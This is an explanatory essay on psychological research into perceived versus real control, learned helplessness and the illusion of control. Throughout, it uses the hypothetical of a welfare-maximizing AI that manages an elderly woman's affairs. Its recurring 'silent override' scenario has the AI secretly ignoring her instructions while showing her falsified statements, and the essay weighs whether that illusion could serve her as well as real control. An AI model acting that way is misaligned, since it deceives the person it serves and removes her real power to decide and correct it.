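# Perceived Control, Autonomy and Human Wellbeing: The Psychological Evidence and What It Implies for a Welfare-Maximizing AI

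## What control, autonomy and wellbeing mean in this research

Perceived control is a person's belief that their own actions affect what happens to them. Psychologists have studied it for more than fifty years, in laboratories, workplaces and nursing homes, partly because people who report more of it also tend to report better health and less distress. Skinner (1996), in *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, analyzed more than 100 of the field's terms related to control and proposed a basic division between objective control, subjective control and experiences of control.

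A welfare-maximizing AI is a hypothetical system whose only aim is that human lives go as well as possible. It might handle a person's money or medical care better than the person could. It would have no reason to respect people's decisions for their own sake, so it would leave people in charge only if being in charge made their lives go better. The psychological evidence seems to support the idea that being in charge does this, but much of it concerns the feeling of being in charge, and a capable enough system might be able to give people that feeling without giving them actual control.

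### One person, four arrangements

Ruth is 70 and lives alone, and an AI system looks after her savings, heating and medical care. Under *effective choice*, the system advises and Ruth decides. If she asks it to sell her shares and put the money in a savings account, it tells her it thinks this is a mistake, then does as she asked. Under *silent override*, Ruth sees the same screens and gives the same instructions. Her statement shows a savings account, but the system has kept the shares because it expects her to be better off with them. Under *open management*, the system makes the decisions and tells her that it does. Under *revocable delegation*, Ruth has knowingly handed over the decisions, can see what the system does, and can take back any decision at any time.

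Now suppose her income, the temperature of her rooms and her treatment turn out identical in all four cases. Psychologists call an experiment with this structure a yoked design, where two subjects receive identical events but only one can affect them. Any difference between the subjects must then come from control.

Ruth has real control over an outcome when her actions change how likely it is. She has a sense of control when she believes or feels that they do, whether or not she is right, and false control when she has that sense without real control over the outcome. Psychologists who study motivation use "autonomy" to mean acting willingly and endorsing what one does.

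| Arrangement | Real control | Sense of control | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective choice | Yes | Usually | Usually, unless someone pressures her |
| Silent override | No | Yes, until she finds out | Unclear: she endorses something that is not happening |
| Open management | No | Little or none | Possible, if she agrees with the arrangement |
| Revocable delegation | Yes, through the power to take decisions back | Usually | Yes, if she delegated willingly |

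### Real control and contingency

Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, a review by two of the psychologists who began the research on learned helplessness and a neuroscientist colleague, define control with two probabilities. One is the probability of an outcome if the subject acts, and the other is its probability if the subject does not. When the two differ, the subject has control. When they are equal for every available act, it has none. The difference is the contingency, which researchers also write as ΔP:

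contingency = P(outcome if one acts) − P(outcome if one does not)

Suppose Ruth's living room reaches 21 degrees on 85 of every 100 evenings when she turns up the thermostat, and on 25 of every 100 when she leaves it alone. The contingency is 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60. If the system heats the room on its own, so that it reaches 21 degrees on 85 of every 100 evenings whether or not she turns up the thermostat, the contingency is 0.85 − 0.85 = 0. On the evenings when she turns it up, her experience is the same as before.

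The scale runs from +1 to −1, according to *Context and Time in Causal Learning*. A negative value still counts as control, and only zero means no control. If turning the dial up made a warm room less likely, Ruth could improve her chances of a warm room by leaving the dial alone.

This means that silent override can leave a person with no control even when the system carries out most of her instructions. Suppose the system carries out nine out of ten of Ruth's instructions because it agrees with them, and quietly replaces the tenth. Ruth has no control, rather than 90 percent control, because in the other nine cases the system would have done the same thing if she had asked for something else. With revocable delegation, she does have control. On an ordinary day she does nothing and the system decides, but the outcome still depends on her as long as she could successfully take the decision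 back.

People can detect contingency to some degree. *Investigating the sense of agency and its relation to subclinical traits* describes an experiment by Shanks and Dickinson that resembles the thermostat case. Pressing a button produced an outcome with a probability of 0.85 in every group, and the groups differed only in how often the outcome occurred without a press. Participants' ratings of control varied with the contingency, although the paper criticizes experiments of that period for using very few trials.

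ΔP suits events that either happen or do not, like a light coming on. *Internality and the internalisation of failure* uses a broader definition, in which an environment is controllable to the extent that the available actions lead to desired outcomes quickly, reliably and cheaply enough. Under this definition, a right of appeal gives Ruth little control if appeals take three years, even if they always succeed.

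Outside the laboratory, nobody knows what would have happened if a person had acted differently. To show that someone feels control they lack, a researcher has to know how much control the person really has, and *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* points out that this is almost never possible in the real world. Large surveys therefore mostly measure the sense of control, and researchers can usually only guess how much real control the respondents have.

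### Sense of control and its neighbours

Researchers measure perceived control by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "I have control over the things that happen to me". Thompson and Schlehofer, in *Perceived Control*, split this belief into two parts. Locus of control is a belief about whether good outcomes come from people's own actions (an internal locus) or from outside forces (an external locus). Self-efficacy is the belief that one has the skills to carry out the actions that bring those outcomes. For example, someone who is sure that exercise lowers blood pressure, but equally sure that she will give it up within a week, has an internal locus of control, low self-efficacy, and little sense of control over her blood pressure.

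Definitions of locus of control differ slightly. Thompson and Schlehofer define it as a belief about people in general. LearnLab's *Locus of Control* quotes Julian Rotter's 1966 definition, which is about how people explain the rewards they themselves receive, with luck, fate and powerful others as the external explanations. On either definition, locus of control is a belief, as is self-efficacy, so Ruth could score high on both under silent override.

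Thompson and Schlehofer also describe secondary control, which means adjusting oneself to circumstances instead of changing them. If Ruth cannot get a warmer house, she can try to get used to a cool one.

Predictability is easier to confuse with control because the two usually occur together. *Isolating the Effects of Control, Choice, and Prediction* (Langlois, Cramer and Mohagen, 2002) separates them with everyday cases. Someone who has heard the forecast can predict a rainstorm but not control it, while someone who orders from a menu in a language they don't understand controls what arrives without being able to predict it. Predictability can be beneficial on its own. *Restoring Psychology's Role in Peptic Ulcer* reviews animal experiments in which two groups went through identical stressful events, and the group that got a short warning before each event was less vulnerable to gastric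 ulcers afterwards. So when a study gives people control and they do better, part of the benefit may come from knowing what is going to happen. Under open management, Ruth could have plenty of predictability, since the system could show her its plans a month ahead.

Having a choice is also a separate concept. Langlois and colleagues told 63 students that they would proofread medical manuscripts for either 2 or 20 minutes, depending on a card in one of two envelopes. Some students picked an envelope knowing that the two cards differed, and others picked one knowing that both cards gave the same time. For the rest, the experimenter flipped a coin. The students whose pick made a difference reported more control and responsibility than everyone else. Those who picked between envelopes they knew were equivalent reported no more control than those who watched the coin flip.

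That result is mildly reassuring because it suggests that empty choices do not fool people. But a sign on the table had told the students that the choice was empty, and people get no such notice when their choices are silently overridden. *Transcranial direct-current stimulation enhances Pavlovian tendencies during intermittent loss of control* describes an earlier yoked experiment in which some participants lost control over their rewards and losses for part of the task while their partners kept it. Both groups won and lost equally often, and at the end the participants who had lost control did not report having had less of it. In the later study, the researchers also lowered the rate of reward, and self-reported control dropped. Two experiments cannot establish much, but the pattern fits the idea that people judge their control partly by how well things are going. If so, people might not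 notice losing control to a welfare-maximizing AI, because it would be designed to make things go well.

Researchers can measure real and felt control separately in the same people. In *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025) gave electric shocks and bursts of noise to most of their 168 young adults. They told everyone who received the shocks and noise that the correct key press would stop them, but this was true for only one group. They also asked participants five times during the task how much control they felt. How felt control changed over the session predicted emotional reactions even after accounting for real control. The study is only partly comparable to silent override, because the researchers adjusted the timing so that participants without control could notice this more easily.

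### Autonomy

Self-determination theory, a theory of motivation developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, treats autonomy as a basic psychological need. Autonomy here means acting willingly, which differs from being independent or controlling outcomes. If Ruth takes tablets on her doctor's advice because she thinks the doctor is right, she acts autonomously while relying on somebody else. If she sells her shares because her son has worn her down, her choice takes effect, but she has little autonomy in making it. She could even live autonomously while someone else openly managed her affairs, if she endorsed the arrangement.

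Silent override is a difficult case. Suppose Ruth wholeheartedly endorses the sale of her shares but, without her knowledge, no sale takes place. She would still score high on a questionnaire about whether she acted willingly.

### Wellbeing, and the numbers that describe it

Studies of control use several measures of how people are doing. Life satisfaction is a person's overall rating of their life, often on a scale from 0 to 10. Mood measures ask how good or bad people feel now, or felt today. Symptom scales add up signs of depression, anxiety or physical illness. Mortality studies follow people for years and record who dies. Death records have the advantage that a person's mood can't bias them, as it can self-reports, but a longer life is not always a better one.

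The results come in a few standard forms:

- A correlation, r, describes how closely two measures move together, from −1 through 0 to +1. At r = 0.3, differences in one measure account for about 9 percent of the variation in the other (0.3 squared).
- A standardized difference, d, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individuals differ. At d = 0.5, about 69 percent of the higher-scoring group lies above the other group's average, if scores follow the usual bell curve.
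- A hazard ratio compares the rates at which people in two groups die. A ratio of 0.80 means that, among those still alive at any given time, people in the first group die at a rate 20 percent lower. It does not mean that they live 20 percent longer.

Philosophers use the word "wellbeing" for what is good for a person in itself. Wealth, to take an example from Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), is valuable only as a means. Following Derek Parfit's 1984 book, philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against this standard sorting. According to hedonism, wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. According to desire theories, it consists in getting what one wants. According to objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for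 people in a way that does not reduce to pleasure or to getting what they want. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* mentions autonomy as a possible item on the list, meaning living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. This sense is more demanding than the psychologists', since Ruth can hardly be living an informed life if her bank statement is fake.

The same entry suggests that many people in positive psychology assume that a life goes well to the extent that the person is contented with it. Until Ruth finds out about the silent override, she is as contented under it as under effective choice, and the usual measures could not distinguish the two. She would fill in every questionnaire the same way, and since she gets the same treatment and heating, there is no obvious reason why she would die sooner under silent override.

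### Why a correlation cannot settle the question

*Sense of control buffers against stress* (Fielder, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of the correlational evidence. Its two studies included 768 adults in total, most of whom played a computer game in which they had to stop a spinning wheel at the right moment. Players who felt more in control during the game had lower anxiety and fewer depressive symptoms. They also had lower stress, even after the researchers accounted for how difficult players found the game and how often they won.

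Feeling in control may protect people from distress. Distress may also make people feel less in control, and a depressed player may rate their control low for that reason alone. Money could both increase feelings of control and reduce distress, since richer people have more options and fewer worries. The same person also answers the questions about control and about distress, so a gloomy mood can affect all of the answers. *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* questions the common claim that people who feel in control are healthier, on the grounds that people's values shape how they interpret their experiences. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, a short comment on his 1973 review, Averill (1983) distinguished three kinds of control: acting on the environment, making sense of events, and choosing among courses of action. He reported that each sometimes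 raised stress, sometimes lowered it and sometimes had no effect.

An experiment removes some of these worries. In their second study, Fielder and colleagues had some people play an easily controlled version of the game while others watched relaxing videos, then gave everyone a new task. Playing the game made stress rise about 8 points less, on a 100-point scale, than watching the videos did. But the players could actually stop the wheel, so they had both real control and a sense of control, and we can't tell from this result which of the two helped.

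That gap matters a great deal for a welfare-maximizing AI. If control benefits people only through the sense of having it, and a system can maintain that sense indefinitely, then silently overriding Ruth's choices serves her as well as letting them take effect, at least on a hedonist view. But if people keep a sense of control over many years only when their actions really make a difference, the system has to leave her some real control, even if it rates her investment decisions poorly. A survey could find the same correlation between feeling in control and feeling well in either case.

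Also, the people in existing surveys who lack control are mostly subject to employers, institutions, illness or luck, rather than to someone whose only aim is their welfare. Some of the benefit of control in these surveys presumably arises because people look after their own interests better than anyone else would. If an AI system chose better than Ruth does, deciding for herself would no longer give her that part of the benefit, and she couldn't work out from a correlation how much would remain.

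## How control over a threat prevents helplessness

In the mid-1960s, two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania, Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, gave dogs tones paired with electric shocks that the dogs could not stop. They then moved the dogs to a box where jumping over a barrier ended the shock. Most of these dogs never learned to jump, although dogs without this history learned easily. As Baratta and colleagues recount, the finding was an accident, and two other students in the laboratory, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, set out to explain it. The cause might have been the shocks themselves or the dogs' inability to stop them.

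### The 1967 experiment

Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, describe how they separated these two possibilities with three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the escape group received shocks while in a hammock and could end each shock by pressing a panel with their noses. Each dog in the yoked group received shocks of the same number, length and pattern as a partner in the escape group. Its shock stopped when the partner pressed the panel, but its own presses had no effect. The third group received no shocks in the hammock.

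A day later, all the dogs went into a shuttle box, two compartments separated by a barrier. In the laboratory's usual procedure, a light dimmed and the shock began ten seconds later. A dog could avoid the shock by jumping the barrier before it began, or end it by jumping afterwards. If the dog did not jump, the trial ended one minute after the light dimmed. The escape group and the unshocked group jumped readily, but six of the eight yoked dogs never escaped.

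The escape group had received the same shocks, so the shocks alone could not explain why the helpless dogs failed to escape. The helpless dogs were also physically able to jump the barrier. They sometimes crossed it between trials, and dogs that had sat through the shocks often ran across when someone opened the door on the far side at the end of a session. Some even escaped once during a trial and then went back to sitting through the shocks.

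Between 1965 and 1969 the researchers observed about 150 dogs after inescapable shock, and about a third behaved normally. About 5 percent of dogs with no earlier shocks also failed to learn to escape. Maier and Seligman suspected that the dogs' experiences before they reached the laboratory explained both exceptions.

Maier and Seligman had some reason to think so, because giving dogs control first protected them. Dogs that received escapable shocks before the inescapable ones later escaped normally in the shuttle box. Maier and Seligman called this immunization. According to Baratta and colleagues, these dogs also kept pressing the panel during the inescapable shocks, and pressed it more than dogs with no earlier experience of shock.

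If people resemble dogs in this respect, past control could protect someone from helplessness during a later period without it. Ruth, who has made her own decisions for fifty years, might do well for some time after an AI system took them over. A short trial of open management could therefore make it look less harmful than it is.

### Noise and anagrams

Donald Hiroto repeated the experiment with college students in 1974, using loud noise instead of shocks. One group could turn off the noise by pressing a button, a yoked group could not, and a third group heard no noise. Afterwards, every student heard noise that they could end by moving a hand from one side of a box to the other. Most students from the yoked group sat and put up with the noise.

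Hiroto also told half the students that the box was a test of skill and the other half that the outcome depended on chance. Those told it was chance tended to do poorly whatever had happened to them earlier. The box worked the same way for everyone, so students' beliefs about their control affected how well they did. Students with an external locus of control also became helpless more easily.

In 1975 Hiroto and Seligman found that helplessness could spread from one kind of task to another. Students who had worked on unsolvable problems later failed to escape noise, and students who had heard inescapable noise later solved fewer anagrams. The anagrams all had their letters scrambled in the same order. After inescapable noise, students needed to solve about seven in a row before they saw this pattern, more than the other groups needed.

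### What the subjects were supposed to have learned

Maier and Seligman originally theorized that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did affected when the shock ended, and that they expected the same in the shuttle box. According to the theory, this expectation gave the dogs less reason to try and made it harder for them to notice when something they did worked. An experiment with students supports the claim that it becomes harder to notice success. Maier and Seligman report that students sorted cards against the clock and estimated their chances before each new attempt. Students who had heard inescapable noise hardly changed their estimates after succeeding or failing, as if their performance on one attempt had no bearing on the next.

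Since the theory was about control and not about pain, it predicted that uncontrollable rewards would do similar damage. In 1973 researchers trained some pigeons to press a treadle for food and gave other pigeons food regardless of what they did. The pigeons that got free food were later slower to learn to peck a lighted key for food. Critics replied that these birds might have been slow because they had learned to stand next to the food hopper. A follow-up experiment with a different test found the same slowness, which answered part of this objection. But Maier and Seligman admitted that many of the experiments they reviewed had other possible explanations.

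A person whose AI system takes good care of her is more like the pigeons than the dogs. Under open management, Ruth's house is warm and her bills are paid whatever she does. The pigeon experiments suggest that she might become slower to learn to manage these things herself if she ever had to, but they don't suggest that she would be unhappy in the meantime.

People usually ask themselves why they failed, and the original theory did not account for this. Lyn Abramson, Seligman and John Teasdale revised it in 1978 to do so. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* (Tafet and Ortiz Alonso, 2025) summarizes how psychologists classify people's explanations. An explanation is internal if people blame themselves and external if they blame their circumstances. It is stable if they expect the cause to last and unstable if they don't, and global or specific depending on how much of life they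 think the cause affects.

Suppose three students fail to solve the same impossible anagrams. The first blames her own stupidity, an internal, stable and global cause, so she expects to keep failing, at other things as well. The second blames unfair puzzles, an external and specific cause, so he gives up only on these puzzles. The third blames a bad night's sleep, an internal but unstable cause, and expects to do better tomorrow. All three lacked control to the same degree, but the revised theory predicts lasting and widespread helplessness only in the first.

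In both versions of the theory, people become helpless only if they notice that their actions make no difference. As long as the silent override stays hidden, neither version predicts that Ruth will become helpless. As far as she can tell, her instructions work, so she has no failure to explain.

### The reversal of the theory

The original theory did not explain why helplessness wore off so quickly. Dogs tested 48 hours after a single session of inescapable shock behaved normally, though we would expect an animal to remember something so important about the world for longer. The theory also explained only passivity, but inescapable shock disturbed sleep, reduced eating and increased fear too.

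Maier and Seligman reversed their theory in a 2016 review, and Baratta and colleagues set out the case again in 2023. On the new account, passivity and fear are the unlearned response to prolonged aversive events, and an animal that learns it has control switches that response off. In this view, an active brain process had protected the dogs in the escape group, while the yoked dogs showed the usual effect of long exposure to shock.

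Most of the evidence comes from rats in small boxes with a wheel at the front. Turning the wheel ends a shock to the tail for the rat in control and for its yoked partner, whose own wheel does nothing. The mechanism works roughly as follows:

1. Shock excites the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of about 30,000 cells in the rat's brainstem, about a third of which release serotonin.
2. The serotonin reaches the amygdala, where it increases fear, and another region, the periaqueductal gray, where it suppresses escape. Researchers can produce the same fear and passivity without any shock by activating the serotonin cells with a drug.
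3. If turning the wheel ends the shock, the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, detects this. It excites inhibitory cells in the raphe, and these quiet the serotonin cells.
4. Without that signal, the serotonin cells stay oversensitive for a few days. This would explain why helplessness fades after about the same time.

The raphe is unlikely to detect control by itself, because it is small and lacks the necessary information about touch and movement. The signals that excite it also seem to be the same with and without control. *Activation of a Habenulo–Raphe Circuit Is Critical* reports that, in male rats, escapable and inescapable shocks both activated cells that run to the raphe from the habenula, a structure deep in the brain. The difference between the groups therefore has to come from something that inhibits the raphe.

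### Rats with control but no protection

In one test of this account, Amat and colleagues silenced the prefrontal cortex while rats received shocks. *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* describes how they shut the region down with a drug called muscimol and measured the serotonin released in the raphe. Rats that could end the shocks by turning a wheel learned to do so as quickly as usual. Yet their raphe responded as strongly as if they had no control, and they later froze more and failed to escape in the shuttle box. Silencing the prefrontal cortex made no difference to the yoked rats.

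In another experiment, Amat and colleagues activated the region with a drug instead. The yoked rats then had a weaker raphe response and later escaped well.

| | Prefrontal cortex left alone | Prefrontal cortex altered |
|---|---|---|
| Rat can end the shocks | Protected | Silenced: not protected |
| Rat cannot end the shocks | Not protected | Activated: protected |

Baratta and colleagues conclude that protection depends on prefrontal activity during the shocks, not on whether the rat really has control. This seems to weaken the argument that a welfare-maximizing AI would have to leave people in charge. If a drug can give a rat the full benefit of control, a convincing illusion of control might do the same for a person.

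The experiments don't fully support that conclusion. Nobody knows whether the prefrontal activity comes with a sense of control, since rats cannot report what they feel. The drug also acted directly on the brain, whereas a false bank statement would have to activate the circuit through Ruth's beliefs. In undrugged rats, only real control activated the circuit. Amat and colleagues supplied the signal during shock sessions and then measured freezing and escape. A deception would have to keep working for years, and we cannot tell from these experiments whether a person's brain would keep treating a choice that has no effect as control for that long.

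The silenced rats show that real control is not sufficient for protection, and other experiments help explain why. Rats, like people, can learn an action in two ways. In goal-directed learning, the animal keeps track of whether the action still produces the result, while in habit learning it repeats the action whenever it meets the same cue. When researchers blocked part of the goal-directed system, rats still turned the wheel and ended the shocks, but they lost the protection. They kept it when researchers blocked the corresponding part of the habit system. If the same is true of people, Ruth may get little of this benefit from turning up the thermostat every evening without thinking, even though the thermostat works. Whether she paid attention to what her decisions achieved would then matter more than how many decisions an AI system left to her.

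Amat and colleagues found that activating the prefrontal cortex immunized rats when it was done during inescapable shocks, but not when the rats were receiving no shocks. Baratta and colleagues infer that someone who meets only pleasant events may never become immune to adversity. If so, a system that removed every threat from Ruth's life would remove her chances to build up resistance. She would need less resistance until something happened that no system could prevent, such as the death of her son.

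### Effects that control does not reduce

Even in male rats with working prefrontal circuits, control leaves much of the stress response unchanged. Baratta and colleagues report that escapable and inescapable shocks raise stress hormones by the same amount and for equally long. Both kinds of shock also have the same effects on heart rate and similar bodily functions, and on many immune responses. Both reduce rats' running and their preference for sugar water.

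The sugar water result is some evidence against the idea that control makes life feel better. Researchers often use a rat's preference for sugar water to test whether it can still enjoy things. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso describe loss of interest in pleasure as a possible result of learned helplessness, but the rats that could stop the shocks did no better on this test than the rats that couldn't. Control preserved the rats' ability to act and limited their fear, but the test suggests that it had no effect on their enjoyment, which is what matters to a hedonist.

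The damage from one session of inescapable shock lasts two or three days, but it can last longer if the shocks are repeated. Maier and Seligman report that dogs given several sessions still failed to escape a week later, and that even small amounts of shock had lasting effects on dogs reared in cages, with little experience of controlling anything. Immunization lasts longer still. Rats that controlled a shock in adolescence, at 35 days old, were still protected as adults 56 days later. Control over shock also protected rats against the effects of being attacked by another rat a week later, on a different floor of the building and with different experimenters. So the strongest case for real control in this research may be that it protects people when they later lose control, a benefit that a study would miss if it measured mood only while they had control.

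Almost all of these results come from male animals. *Neurobiology and systems biology of stress resilience* describes the prefrontal mechanism for male rodents only. When Baratta and colleagues tested females, control gave them no protection, either at the time or later. The females turned the wheel as well as the males but relied on the habit system. Dopamine in their prefrontal cortex also stayed high for longer during the shocks. When the researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor there, the females switched to goal-directed learning, and control then protected them.

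### Brain scans with yoked shocks

Limbachia, Morrow and colleagues (2021), in *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas*, scanned people's brains while they watched two circles drift around a screen. Whenever the circles touched, participants received a mild shock and heard a loud buzzer. One group could stop both by pressing a button repeatedly to turn a wheel on the screen. Their yoked partners got shocks of the same length and had to press the button whenever the wheel moved, but their presses did not affect the shocks. The yoked group pressed less often than they were supposed to, averaging about 132 presses compared with 173 in the group with control.

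Two regions involved in anxiety, the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis and part of the insula, responded less strongly to the shocks in people who had control. This fits the idea that control makes a threat less threatening. But sweating, a bodily sign of stress, did not differ between the groups. Based on the rat experiments, control should also increase prefrontal activity, but the main analysis found no clear increase. A possible increase appeared in one frontal area only when the researchers used a looser statistical threshold.

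An experiment with 21 people with a snake phobia further supports the prefrontal account. According to *Controllability Modulates the Anticipatory Response in the Human Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a lower part of the prefrontal cortex was more active before snake videos when participants controlled whether the videos would play. Neither set of scans can show whether the brain is responding to real control or to the sense of having it.

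Meier and colleagues come closer to an answer because they measured the two separately. People who could stop the shocks and noise reported feeling less helpless than those who couldn't. Real control also kept mood from worsening as much, but only in women, which is roughly the reverse of the pattern in rats. Real control had no detectable effect on depressed mood.

Participants whose sense of control stayed low became more depressed during the session than those who felt a moderate amount of control. Of the 80 people who had no real control, 38 reported moderate or rising control. However, the researchers could not assign felt control at random. The people who felt little control also endured slightly more shock and noise per trial, and they may have differed from the others in ways nobody measured. Meier and colleagues tried to raise some participants' confidence by telling them that they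 coped unusually well with stress, but this had no effect on how confident they felt, so the experiment could not test whether confidence would have protected them.

### The wheel-stopping studies

Immunization is harder to test in people because the test requires an experience of control followed by a separate threat. Fielder and colleagues tried to test it in the second of their two online wheel-stopping studies, where 201 people played the game and another 94 watched videos. All 473 people in the first study played the game.

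The researchers could make the wheel easier or harder to stop by changing its speed, the size of the target and how quickly the wheel slowed down. Players' sense of control followed these changes fairly closely. During the game, a sense of control 10 points higher on a 100-point scale went with modestly lower stress, by about 1 point in the first study and 3 points in the second, after allowing for how difficult players found the game.

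The buffering test used the 295 people in the second study. After the game or the videos, some were told they would have to record a five-minute speech for judges about why they deserved their ideal job. Others had to memorize a bread recipe for a quiz. Stress rose by about 13 points among the players and 21 points among the video watchers. The researchers then told everyone that the task was canceled, and stress fell by 20 points among the players and 14 among the video watchers. The difference in relief was less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant in a more complex analysis.

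The comparison group weakens this test. Besides control over a wheel, the players had something to do, got feedback after every attempt and usually had the satisfaction of winning. Any of these might have prepared them better for a stressful task than looking at landscape scenes. Sessions with the videos also took longer, about 54 minutes compared with 40, although the result held when the researchers adjusted for time.

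Reviewers of Fielder and colleagues' paper raised further problems in reviews published with it. One noted that the study was not preregistered, did not separate control from difficulty and the rate of reward, and measured effects only on the same day. Another pointed out that nobody had to give the speech, and that online participants could have told each other this.

The result also only partly matches the rat experiments. In rats, activating the prefrontal cortex immunizes only if a shock is present. Some players in the second study risked losing a £3 bonus, while others could only win money. The players who stood to lose reported more stress during the game, but the game protected them no more than it protected the others. The risk may have been too mild to matter, or people may have benefited from the game for some reason other than control. Testing whether control mattered would have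 required a yoked group, whose members saw the wheel stop at the same moments and won the same money but whose key presses did nothing.

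## When people believe they have control they lack

Players in the wheel-stopping studies could stop the wheel, so their sense of control was mostly accurate. To isolate the effect of feeling in control, researchers have to create that feeling in people who have no control. Geer, Davison and Gatchel did this in 1970 with 40 people and a series of electric shocks.

### The 1970 shock experiment

Participants had to react as fast as they could when each shock began. For the first ten trials, every shock lasted six seconds. The experimenters then told half the participants that reacting faster would shorten the shocks, and told the other half only that the shocks would be shorter. In the second half of the experiment, everyone got three-second shocks, however fast they reacted.

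Both groups received the same shocks, and neither could affect how long the shocks lasted. Yet the people who believed they had control had fewer spontaneous skin conductance responses, which are brief rises in sweating that indicate arousal, and smaller responses when a shock began. Predictability cannot easily explain this difference, because the experimenters had told both groups that the shocks would get shorter.

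This is about as close as a laboratory experiment has come to silent override, and the false belief helped participants. However, Geer and colleagues had made the belief look true. The shocks halved in length while participants were trying to react faster, so nobody saw a quick reaction followed by a long shock. The deception also had to last for only half of one session. Finally, skin conductance measures how aroused people are rather than how well their lives are going.

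Other experiments measured what people reported feeling as well as how much they sweated. *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events*, a paper about people who fear spiders, reviews several in which participants who felt in control reported less anxiety and discomfort while they waited for shocks or loud tones. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe a study in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can make them extremely anxious. Some were given a dial and told it could lower the carbon dioxide level. The dial did nothing, but these patients had fewer panic symptoms and less anxiety than the others.

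Brenders, in a review for communication researchers, concludes that even a false sense of control often makes life better than having none. The shock and panic experiments support this for short periods of fear. The evidence is weaker for situations that aren't frightening, which would presumably make up most of life under a welfare-maximizing AI.

### The button that nobody pressed

Around the same time, David Glass and Jerome Singer studied people who worked while loud noise played. Some participants had a button to stop the noise, but the experimenter asked them to avoid pressing it if they could. Everyone then did puzzles and proofreading in quiet. *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events* reports that the participants who felt they had control did better on these tasks. Squash Magazine, a sports outlet, adds in its retelling that hardly anyone pressed the button.

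People often cite this experiment alongside the shock experiment, but the two differ in the kind of control participants had. Geer and colleagues' participants had false control, because the actions they kept taking had no effect on the length of the shocks. The participants with the button had real control, provided that it worked, since they could have ended the noise at any moment but chose to put up with it.

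Ruth is in a similar position under revocable delegation. If the noise result carries over, she could benefit from having the power to stop the system without ever using it, and so keep the benefit of a system that makes better decisions than she does. But a disconnected button would presumably have helped the participants just as much, as long as nobody tried it. The experiment shows that an option can help people who don't use it, but not whether the option has to be real.

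Squash Magazine compares the button with a finding about charity mailings by the economist John List. Some letters let people tick a box to tell the charity never to contact them again. Recipients tended to leave the box blank, and they gave more money than people who weren't offered the choice, both at the time and in later months. The box may have given them a sense of control, or it may just have made the charity seem considerate.

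### Langer's lotteries

People can overestimate their control even when nobody has lied to them. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer introduced the term "illusion of control" for cases where people expect to succeed more often than the odds justify. In her best-known experiment, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, each with a picture of a football player. Of the 53 buyers, 27 chose their own ticket, and the other 26 got tickets matched to ones that somebody else had chosen. Before the draw, Langer asked how much they would sell their tickets for. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

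In another experiment, she made some people more involved by having them learn the three numbers on their lottery ticket one at a time over successive days, while others learned all three at once. When she offered to exchange the ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds, 64 percent of the more involved group refused, compared with 32 percent of the other. Langer concluded that people confuse chance with skill when a game of chance includes things that usually go with skill, such as choice, competition, familiarity or involvement.

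There are simpler explanations for the high prices. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* that people may have picked a player they liked, or may have dreaded selling a ticket that might win. The effect of choice has also been hard to reproduce. A statistics blog post, *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), quotes Kühberger and colleagues, who failed to reproduce it in all four experiments they ran in 1995. They allowed that the effect might exist but thought it highly volatile.

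Klusowski and colleagues then ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, people either picked three numbers from 1 to 6 or received three at random, and won if the computer drew one of theirs. On a nine-point scale, those who picked rated their chance of winning at 5.49 and the others at 5.45, which is no real difference. In later experiments, where a prize was in one of several boxes, a minority of people did rate the box they had chosen as more likely to win. Clark and Wohl explain that when Klusowski and colleagues also asked for ratings before the choice, these people had already favored that box, so their choice reflected the false belief rather than causing it.

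Clark and Wohl think this leaves Langer's idea largely intact. Real lottery players pick birthdays because they already think those numbers are special. On this view, choice is one of several things that can strengthen a belief that a game involves more than chance.

One of the 17 experiments bears directly on whether false control makes people happier. Klusowski and colleagues put four identical-looking chocolates in front of each participant and said that the flavors might differ, though all four were plain dark chocolate. Some participants chose one and the rest received one at random. After eating it, the choosers rated their satisfaction at 7.11 out of 9 and the others at 7.00, again too small a difference to mean anything. The choosers got no extra pleasure from making a choice they wrongly thought might matter. But because the chocolates looked the same, they had no way to pick a flavor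 they liked. Someone who thinks she has picked her favorite might react differently.

### A light that comes on anyway

People are also bad at judging their control over something that happens often. In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson gave students a button and a light. On each trial, a student chose whether to press the button, and then the light either came on or stayed off. According to *Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios* (Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock, 2023), Alloy and Abramson varied the students' real control from 0 to 75 percent. Students who had more control generally felt that they had more, but those who had none made interesting mistakes.

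Suppose a student gets 40 trials, and the light comes on in three out of four whatever she does. She wants it on, so she presses the button in 32 of the trials.

| | Light comes on | Light stays off | Probability of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| She presses (32 trials) | 24 | 8 | 24/32 = 0.75 |
| She does not press (8 trials) | 6 | 2 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

The contingency is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, so she has no control. But she has seen the light come on 24 times after a press and only 6 times without one. If she compares those counts instead of the two probabilities, the button seems to work very well. If the light had come on only one time in four, it would have followed just 8 of her 32 presses, and she would have had less reason to think the button worked.

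*Reducing the causal illusion* (2025) confirms that the illusion tends to be strong both when the outcome is common and when people perform the supposed cause often. The student could discover that the button doesn't affect the light by pressing it less often, but as long as she wants the light on and thinks the button helps, she has a reason to keep pressing it.

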